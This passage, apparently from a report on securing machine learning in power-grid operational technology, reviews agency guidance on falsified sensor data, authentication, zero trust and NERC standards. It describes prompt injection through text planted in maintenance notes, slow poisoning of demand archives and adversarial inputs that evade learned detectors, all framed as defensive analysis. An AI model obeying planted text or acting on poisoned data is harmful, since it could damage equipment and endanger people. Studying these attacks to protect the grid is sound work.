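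Many organisations would struggle with the inventory. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large operators. Most couldn't see every asset on their OT networks, and 52% named old equipment as a visibility problem. The findings are believable, although Palo Alto Networks benefits from them. A list of AI components may be even harder to compile, because a supplier can add a model in a software update.

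Operators should also define safe limits for their equipment and a known good state they can restore it to. The agencies expect that operators with more mature processes may move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection. Keeping the fixed limits as well would be wise, because simulated attacks have evaded many learned detectors, and a cap on how much a transformer's setting may change in an hour works even if the detector fails.

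The agencies also tell operators to find out how often a model raises false alarms and to compare that with how often real events occur. When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false, so operators who made this comparison before buying a detector would know how much work to expect from it.

The agencies want people involved in important decisions. For active systems, which control equipment directly, they advise limiting what the model can do without a person and adding points at which someone must intervene. Regular involvement also keeps staff in practice for when the model fails.

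Operators need a fallback, which may be conventional automation or manual operation, in case the AI model fails. The agencies advise setting thresholds in advance, so that control returns to a non-AI system if the model's outputs become unsafe or it performs too poorly. They also want incident plans to cover how to bypass or replace the model.

Operators may not be able to run their systems manually for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure is only a rough guide here, because losing one learned controller is a much smaller problem than losing all automation. Still, a utility that replaces a conventional voltage controller would do well to keep the old one working.

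### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. An operator who believed such information might damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

In the guidance, "safety" means preventing physical harm to people and property. The warning clearly applies to a language model that decides whether a line is dead before a crew touches it, but it doesn't apply to one that drafts a maintenance report. ERCOT's idea of a language model that recommends load shedding in an emergency is harder to classify. An operator would make the final decision, but might simply accept the recommendation if there were only seconds to act.

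The agencies also mention prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into a language model's input that the model then treats as an instruction. If a model reads maintenance notes along with sensor data, text planted in the notes could make its output wrong even if every measurement were genuine. Checks on voltages and power flows would not detect the planted text.

The warning fits the results of *FLARE*, in which small language models restored power less well than conventional methods. Even a much better model could not detect consistent false readings without independent information.

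### A voltage controller receives a false reading

In the earlier voltage example, an intruder subtracts 0.06 from every reading, and in three hourly steps the controller raises the true voltage from 1.00 to 1.0525, above the limit of 1.05.

The agencies' advice helps more when the intruder changes the reading on the link between the SCADA system and the controller, because the operator's screen still shows the true voltage. If the intruder changes it in the RTU, the screen, the logs and the controller all receive the same false number.

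| Recommendation | Only the controller gets the false reading | The operator's screen shows it too |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and access control | May prevent the change | May keep the intruder out of the RTU, but can't correct its readings afterwards |
| Human approval | The operator sees 1.00 and can reject the increase | The operator sees 0.94 and will probably approve it |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | A comparison with SCADA reveals the gap | The logs and SCADA agree |
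| Safe range for the voltage | An alarm sounds when the voltage passes 1.05 | The only alarm warns of low voltage |
| Fallback threshold | The high voltage triggers a return to the old controller | The model seems to be working, so nothing happens |
| Alternative sensor on a separate route | Reveals the error | Reveals the error |
| Cap on each change | Limits the error | Limits the error |

In the RTU case, the safe range makes things worse. The first false reading, 0.94, is below the lower limit of 0.95, so the operator gets a low-voltage alarm and a recommendation to raise the voltage. Approving the recommendation is the correct response to the information on the screen. Over the next hours the reading climbs towards 1.00, which seems to confirm the decision.

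Returning to the old controller wouldn't help either if it uses the same reading. It might respond less erratically than a learned one, but it would still try to raise a voltage that is already high enough. A local device with its own sensor could do better, as long as the intruder hasn't altered that sensor.

The agencies' most useful suggestion here is that staff check an AI system's output against alternative sensors or their own senses. In this example, a customer's meter or a technician's voltmeter would show a voltage 0.06 higher than the one on the screen. The agencies don't specify that the second measurement should arrive by a separate route, but it may add little if it doesn't, because readings from two sensors that report through the same compromised RTU can both be false.

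The joint guidance also suggests using changes in the system's state to trigger human intervention. Suppose each transformer step changes the voltage by 0.00625, and the controller must stop after four steps in the same direction until someone has checked an independent measurement. The voltage could then rise only from 1 to 1.025, well within the limit. The rule would work even if nobody suspected an attack, but it would also interrupt the controller during some genuine voltage problems.

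An hourly controller leaves time for such checks, but one that sheds load within seconds of a fault does not.

### The missing robustness test

The agencies name adversarial inputs once, as an example of an attack that operators should include in their threat models. They mention data poisoning in the same place and again in their advice on protecting data. But they set no robustness test, metric or threshold, and the document's only performance figures are for the imaginary generator project.

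Two utilities could therefore follow the advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. One might test its wind forecaster with random errors and missing data, while the other might hire specialists to search for the most damaging changes. The German wind model described earlier withstood random changes but not deliberately chosen ones of the same size, so only the first utility would have approved it.

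A useful test would need to specify which data the attacker can change, by how much and for how long, what the attacker knows, and how much harm is acceptable. For the voltage controller in the example, a utility might require the true voltage to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 for six hours while an attacker lowers every reading from one RTU by up to 0.06. The controller would fail in the third hour. With a cap of 0.00625 an hour, the voltage would reach only 1.0375 after six hours, so the controller would pass.

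However, that result assumes the true voltage starts at 1.00. On a sunny afternoon it might already be 1.03, and then even the capped controller would exceed the limit in the fourth hour. Writing down the test forces the utility to consider such cases and to ask how quickly staff can detect a false reading, which is more practical than asking vaguely about robustness.

The agencies recommend continuously updating models with new OT data to make them more accurate, but frequent updates also give an intruder more chances to poison the model. The agencies want operators to watch for manipulation and to validate models in simulation before deployment, which could catch some of the damage. They don't say how an operator should check new records before training on them. A utility could hold new data back for a few weeks and compare it with independent measurements, although its model would then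 adapt more slowly.

### Criticism and the case for general advice

In *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens welcomed the guidance but criticised it for offering very little on how to contain an AI system after an attacker has compromised it. He also objected that the agencies assume operators will detect the manipulation. According to Sarkar, intruders spend an average of 237 days in OT networks, so poisoned data could do harm for months.

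He is a little unfair about containment, since limiting a model's actions, disabling its features and falling back to conventional control all reduce the damage. His objection about detection is stronger. In the voltage example, human approval and the fallback threshold both fail because nothing on the screen looks wrong. He wants operators to adopt zero trust, under which no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. This would make it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another, but a compromised sensor with a valid identity could still send false readings.

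Others doubt that AI needs much special treatment. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should face little risk from embedded AI. These standards divide a network into zones and allow only traffic that the operator has explicitly approved to pass between them. If an AI feature tries to contact an outside server without permission, the network blocks the connection.

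Reynolds's argument works well for unwanted connections but less well for false data, because a falsified voltage reading travels from the RTU to the control centre along a route the operator has approved. A strict network design reduces the number of places from which an intruder can alter the reading, but the model can still respond badly to any false data that gets through.

A more basic problem is that many networks aren't ready for AI. In *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, the expert Maesschalck argues that adding AI will fail unless operators first deal with existing weaknesses. Some devices can't supply enough data for AI systems, and missing inventories make it harder to predict how systems will affect each other. The agencies raise similar concerns about old equipment. An operator with a small budget might reasonably decide to fix these problems and leave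 AI for later.

Marcus Fowler, who heads the federal business of Darktrace, one of the contributors, was more positive. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, he praised the emphasis on anomaly detection and safe operating limits, and argued that small deviations can matter a great deal in physical systems. That is true, but such monitoring may miss a deviation that an attacker has designed to look normal.

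Keeping the advice general makes sense because the same document has to serve water companies, factories and grid operators, and a limit on voltage errors would be irrelevant to the first two. Even among grids, an error that is harmless on one network may overload a line on another. Fixed test values could also go out of date quickly, or encourage suppliers to train models to withstand attacks only up to the specified size.

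Seven countries can also agree more easily on general advice, and it can be useful without any numbers. A small utility may have no machine learning specialist, and asking who can disable a model or what happens when it fails would already be an improvement. An engineer who opposes a risky project can cite the recommendations of nine agencies instead of relying on personal judgement.

These reasons explain why the agencies didn't set one threshold for everyone, but not why they didn't ask each operator to set its own. The imaginary generator project has specific targets for costs and downtime. A similar example, perhaps half a page long, could have shown how much falsified data a system should withstand, and a utility could have adapted it to its own network.

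### Revisions since publication

The agencies do not appear to have revised the document by October 2026. Its version history lists only the original release, and ASD's ACSC (2025) last updated its announcement on 4 December 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still referred to the December 2025 guidance when covering newer NSA advice.

Later US documents on the subject may say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to make this change in official communications, and that the two terms have the same legal meaning. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* describes one such document, from NIST, the NSA and CISA. An operator who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss advice that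 applies to its forecasting model.

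## Other US guidance and rules on grid data, communications and fallback

The December 2025 guidance tells operators to protect their models' data and to keep a fallback, but it doesn't explain how to check that a reading is genuine or how long a fallback should last. Documents from other US agencies give more detail on both. All of this advice is voluntary except NERC's reliability standards, which leave out much of the data that learned models use.

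### Signed records for training data

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting the data behind AI models. It relies mainly on hashes, digital signatures and provenance records, which show where data came from and who has changed them. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guide to owners of critical infrastructure, among others.

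A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one temperature in a ten-year archive produces a different hash, so a utility that has kept the original hash can tell that the archive has changed. But an intruder who can reach the stored hash could replace it. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a secret key, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. The agencies recommend that the original data be signed and that anyone who later corrects a record sign the correction. They also recommend a signed log that lets people add entries but not change old ones.

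Suppose an intruder lowers the archived demand for hot days, as in the earlier heatwave example. Under the agencies' advice, the utility checks the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, staff abort the training and audit the whole database, so they would find the change before the model learned from it.

This works only for changes made after someone has signed the data. If a meter or weather supplier delivered a false value, the signature preserves it. The NSA and its partners acknowledge a similar limit in content credentials, which are signed labels showing a file's origin and edits. These labels help people judge whether a file is authentic, but they don't show that its content is true.

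The agencies also suggest that buyers ask for formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A utility that uses a ready-made foundation model for forecasting usually can't inspect the training data, so a certificate may be the best assurance it can get. But because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

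Much of the guide concerns data gathered from the web, which matters little to a utility that trains on its own records, but one of the attacks it describes could be adapted for use against a utility. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so someone can insert false text just before a page is copied and have it preserved before an editor notices. The agencies' remedies are to randomise the order of the copying or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. A utility that always retrains on the first of the month gives an intruder a similar opportunity. It could instead retrain on unpredictable dates, which would force the intruder to leave false records in place for longer, making discovery more likely.

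### Poisoning or drift?

Models also lose accuracy without any attack, for example when customers buy heat pumps or factories close. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change is more likely to be this kind of drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. They reason that attackers often want quick and large effects.

On a power grid, the rule can raise false alarms and miss real attacks. The pandemic changed PJM's demand abruptly in 2020 without any attack. A patient intruder could lower new demand records by 0.25% in the first month, 0.5% in the second and so on, reaching 3% after a year. Each step would be far smaller than a forecaster's normal error. Intruders in Ukraine and Poland seem to have had access for months before they did any damage, so such a slow attack is plausible.

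A better test would be to compare the archive with a separate record before retraining. If demand has really fallen by 3%, customers' bills should show it too, since they come from different meters.

The agencies also suggest adding more clean data so that poisoned examples are a small minority, but this might not help against a selective attack. If a region has ten very hot days a year and an intruder has altered the records for eight of them, a thousand extra records of mild weather won't help the model predict demand in a heatwave.

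In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure that divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in an AI system's design or use. It wrote them under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidelines were voluntary, so the revocation did not relieve utilities of any duty. An operator looking for advice would do better to start with the more specific documents that followed.

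### Why grid messages often carry no proof of origin

Signed archives give little protection if an intruder can change a reading before it is archived. Many industrial devices still use protocols (agreed message formats) that were designed for reliability and assume that anything connected to the network belongs there. A server that receives "95 MW" in such a format cannot check which device sent it. CISA said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that an attacker can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit".

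Authentication fixes this weakness. The RTU at the substation uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message and sends the code with it. If an intruder on the link changes 95 to 70, the code no longer matches, and the intruder can't calculate a new one without the key. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp that is included in the code's calculation. Otherwise the intruder could record a genuine reading of 70 MW on a quiet night and replay it on a busy afternoon.

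When the check fails, the control centre can reject the message, leaving it with a missing reading instead of a false one. The intruder can still block messages, but operators notice and handle missing readings much better than false ones.

Authentication also makes hidden falsifications harder to build, for the same reason that trusted meters do. A utility that can authenticate only some of its links could start with those carrying the readings it would choose for trusted meters. However, authentication protects a reading only on its way to the control centre.

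### What stops utilities from adopting authentication

Secure versions of common protocols, such as DNP3 Secure Authentication, have existed since the early 2000s. In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, based on interviews with operators in energy, water, transport, chemicals, and food and agriculture. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes what the operators told CISA.

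Cost was a main obstacle. Upgrading a component to support secure messages could cost as much as the component itself, sometimes plus a licence fee. The operators often preferred to spend the money on dividing up and monitoring their networks, because those costs were easier to predict.

The operators also had difficulty with keys and certificates. A certificate ties a device to its key and expires after a set time. If nobody renews it, the receiving device may reject genuine messages, perhaps including one that should trip a breaker. Most of the operators needed outside help to manage certificates. Responsibility was often unclear because operations staff managed the field devices while security staff managed the certificates. Some operators considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. That seems a sensible compromise, since an expired certificate on a genuine device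 is much less dangerous than no authentication.

Operators also worried about delay. One international standard for substations allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old device might take longer than that to calculate a code. This justifies caution with relays, but it is a weak reason to leave the readings that feed the state estimator unprotected, because SCADA servers collect those every few seconds or even once a minute.

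Some of the reluctance arose because many operators wrongly thought secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Operators can sign a message without encrypting it. CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly and encrypting only where secrecy matters, such as for passwords.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that frequently updated process values are often not worth encrypting on devices with little computing power. The AI data guide, which CISA also endorsed, recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. The two guides conflict for a utility with old RTUs. Signing readings matters more than encrypting them for stopping false ones, but anyone who intercepts unencrypted readings can train a generative model on them, as the attacker did in the 300-bus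 simulation. CISA does want encryption for data that enter or leave the control network, especially over outside telecom lines, which would cover many of the links between substations and control centres.

Where a device can't support authentication, a utility can add it with a gateway in front of the device, but the link between the two remains exposed. Gateways also won't suit every site. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure argues that many sites can't safely add cryptography to old equipment and will have to rely on monitoring and other layers of defence.

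### False data with a valid signature

Authentication shows who sent a message and that it arrived unchanged. The next table applies this to different ways of falsifying the 95 MW reading and to a false temperature forecast.

| What the intruder does | Does the authentication check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Changes the reading on the link to the control centre | Yes |
| Replays an old reading | Only if messages carry a counter or time |
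| Changes the reading between an old RTU and its gateway | No, the gateway signs the false value |
| Tampers with the sensor | No, the RTU signs the false value |
| Takes control of the RTU and its key | No |
| Changes the reading inside the SCADA server | No, the server has already checked it |
| Feeds false observations to a weather supplier | No, the supplier signs a forecast it believes |

In the last five cases, a valid signature could even make staff more confident in a false number. To catch these cases, an operator needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor or another weather supplier. The AI data guide similarly suggests trusting an item of web data only if it appears on many different websites.

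Authentication is still worth having because an attacker on a shared communications line could otherwise alter readings from dozens of substations at one point. With authentication, the attacker would have to break into devices at each substation or reach the control centre.

### When the intruder is already inside

Zero trust assumes that an intruder has already got in. NERC's *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operating Technology* (2023), a white paper rather than a standard, rejects network location alone as a basis for trust. In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State published a guide to applying zero trust to OT.

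The CISA guide describes controls that would limit what an intruder could do with a maintenance contractor's stolen password. The contractor can enter the OT network only through one closely monitored computer, which requires a second proof of identity. Access lasts only for the agreed maintenance period, and software records the session. Permissions can be as narrow as a single value in a controller, so the contractor might be able to read a transformer's temperature but not change its voltage setting. Internal barriers make it hard to move from one substation's equipment to another's.

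These barriers are especially useful against false data injection, because falsifying data consistently usually requires access to many readings. If an attack needs readings from six substations, and the intruder has an independent 50% chance of getting past the barriers at each, the chance of reaching all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But if every site shares a default password, as many devices did at the Polish wind and solar farms, an intruder who gets into one site can probably get into the rest, so the extra barriers add very little.

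The April guide also covers monitoring. One method learns normal network traffic patterns and flags departures from them. Another flags anything outside a list of permitted behaviour, so it would catch a command to disable a device even if the software had never seen one. If messages carry no authentication, message rates can reveal some impostors. An RTU that the server polls every five seconds should send 12 replies a minute, but the server may receive 24 if a second device starts replying in the RTU's name. This check only partly substitutes for authentication, because an intruder who alters genuine replies in transit leaves the count at 12.

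This kind of monitoring should produce fewer false alarms than a detector that looks for unusual loads, because the same machines on a control network exchange much the same messages for years, while customers change their behaviour all the time. The learning period still has to include rare events, such as a storm or a switch to the backup control centre, or the software will raise false alarms during these events, when staff are busiest.

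How monitoring software responds to an alarm also matters. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warns that automatic countermeasures could interrupt the service they are meant to protect. Justin Chin of Ping Identity suggests running new gateways in a monitoring-only mode at first, then tightening the rules gradually. Both companies sell access controls, which makes their warnings about overusing them more believable. On a grid, blocking a suspicious RTU could remove good readings from the state estimator, and so could a false alarm from a learned detector.

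On 8 October 2026 the NSA published zero-trust advice, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*, mainly for military networks, national security systems and defence contractors. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the NSA says the advice also applies to people who protect critical infrastructure outside defence, and its announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA sees a risk both in adding AI to OT, which gives intruders new things to attack, and in intruders' own use of AI to explore networks and develop attacks faster. If that use continues, the difficulty of learning a grid's layout may protect utilities less than it used to.

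Like authentication, zero trust cannot establish that a reading is correct. It can confirm that a 70 MW reading came from the right RTU, over a permitted route, at the expected time, but not that the line is carrying 70 MW.

### Running the grid when nobody trusts the network

CISA announced its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the planning scenario as a geopolitical conflict in which operators can't trust their telecoms, internet, vendors or upstream services, and intruders already have a foothold in the OT network. CISA wants operators to be able to isolate themselves and to recover while isolated.

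A utility isolates itself by disconnecting its OT from business networks and outside companies before an attack can spread through them. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* lists tested recovery plans, local procedures and, where needed, manual operation as part of recovery. Preparation includes documenting systems, backing up important files, and practising how to replace equipment or switch to manual control, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026).

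Isolation would affect a utility's learned models before most of its other software. A forecaster that runs on a supplier's servers would stop at once. One that runs on site would lose its weather feed, and a model that uses temperatures as inputs may forecast poorly without them. A utility could prepare by keeping a simpler model that uses only past demand and the calendar, and by testing it occasionally on normal days. Staff would also need a copy of each on-site model saved before the suspected intrusion, along with its training data, because the poisoning could have begun long before the most recent backup.

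Cutting outside links removes one route for false data but does not stop an intruder who is already altering readings inside. It may also make the false readings harder to spot, because staff lose the data from neighbouring grids and the second weather supplier that could have exposed them. Someone would then have to go to the substation and read the meter to check the readings.

Manual operation on that scale takes a lot of people. Suppose a utility needs one trained person at each of 40 substations around the clock. In a two-day emergency, 80 people working 12-hour shifts could cover them. Over two weeks of normal eight-hour shifts, the utility would have 1,680 shifts to fill, which takes 168 people if each works ten. Many utilities automated their substations to avoid employing that many people.

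Few respondents to the SANS survey thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, and a geopolitical crisis could easily last longer. However, an organisation that can't do everything by hand may still be able to keep its most important services going, which is all CISA asks. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Cybersecurity Dive in a statement that infrastructure operators must be able to keep delivering "at a minimum" crucial services. For a grid, this might mean supplying hospitals and water pumps while other customers take turns without power.

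CISA offers assessments to help operators identify what would prevent them from isolating or recovering, though MeriTalk reports that infrastructure related to defence comes first. The initiative isn't binding, but in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to influence regulators, insurers and courts after an incident. The firm has an interest in making such risks sound serious, but its argument is plausible. A utility that had ignored this advice would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen a long loss of communications.

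### What NERC's standards require

Violating NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid can lead to fines. CIP-002 requires owners to sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, and the stricter requirements apply to the first two groups. The largest control centres are high impact. A power plant's systems are generally rated medium impact only if the plant can produce at least 1,500 MW.

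CIP-012 is the standard that comes closest to addressing false data injection. It requires operators to protect real-time data from unauthorised disclosure and modification as it travels between control centres. Operators may choose the method, and encryption is the obvious one. A revised version, effective July 2026, adds protection against data loss. But the standard does not cover the link from a substation to its control centre, where an intruder could change the 95 MW reading before any other control centre received it.

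CIP-015, which FERC approved in June 2025, requires operators to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, and to detect and evaluate unusual activity. For years, the standards had focused on the networks' outer edges. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and the other medium-impact sites it covers have until October 2030. FERC also told NERC to extend the standard to some systems outside the protected networks, including those that control access to them. This monitoring might reveal an intruder moving between machines, but it may not reveal a false reading that arrives through a normal message.

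Low-impact sites face lighter rules, mostly in CIP-003. A version effective April 2026 adds controls on vendors' remote access, which would help against intrusions through a supplier's connection. Many wind and solar farms are low impact, and the smallest ones, along with most local distribution networks, fall outside the CIP standards. Many of the sites hit in the Polish attack would probably have been in one of these groups if they were in the United States, even though the attackers hit at least 30 sites together.

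None of these standards has requirements specific to machine learning, but they can still cover a learned model because of what it does or where it runs. The main test is whether the loss or misuse of a system would harm the operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that switched transmission lines would easily meet this test, and a learned state estimator probably would too. The owner would have to control access to the system and manage changes to it, but would not have to test how the model responds to deliberately falsified inputs.

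A day-ahead demand forecaster would probably not meet the test, because a false forecast takes hours to cause a shortage. Unless the forecaster runs inside the same protected network as the EMS, the CIP standards may require the owner to do little to secure it and nothing to check the weather data it receives. The standards usually wouldn't apply to learned voltage control on a local network either, because they don't cover local distribution. The binding rules are therefore weak for forecasting, which is the most common use of machine learning on the grid and the one where false data would be easiest to supply.
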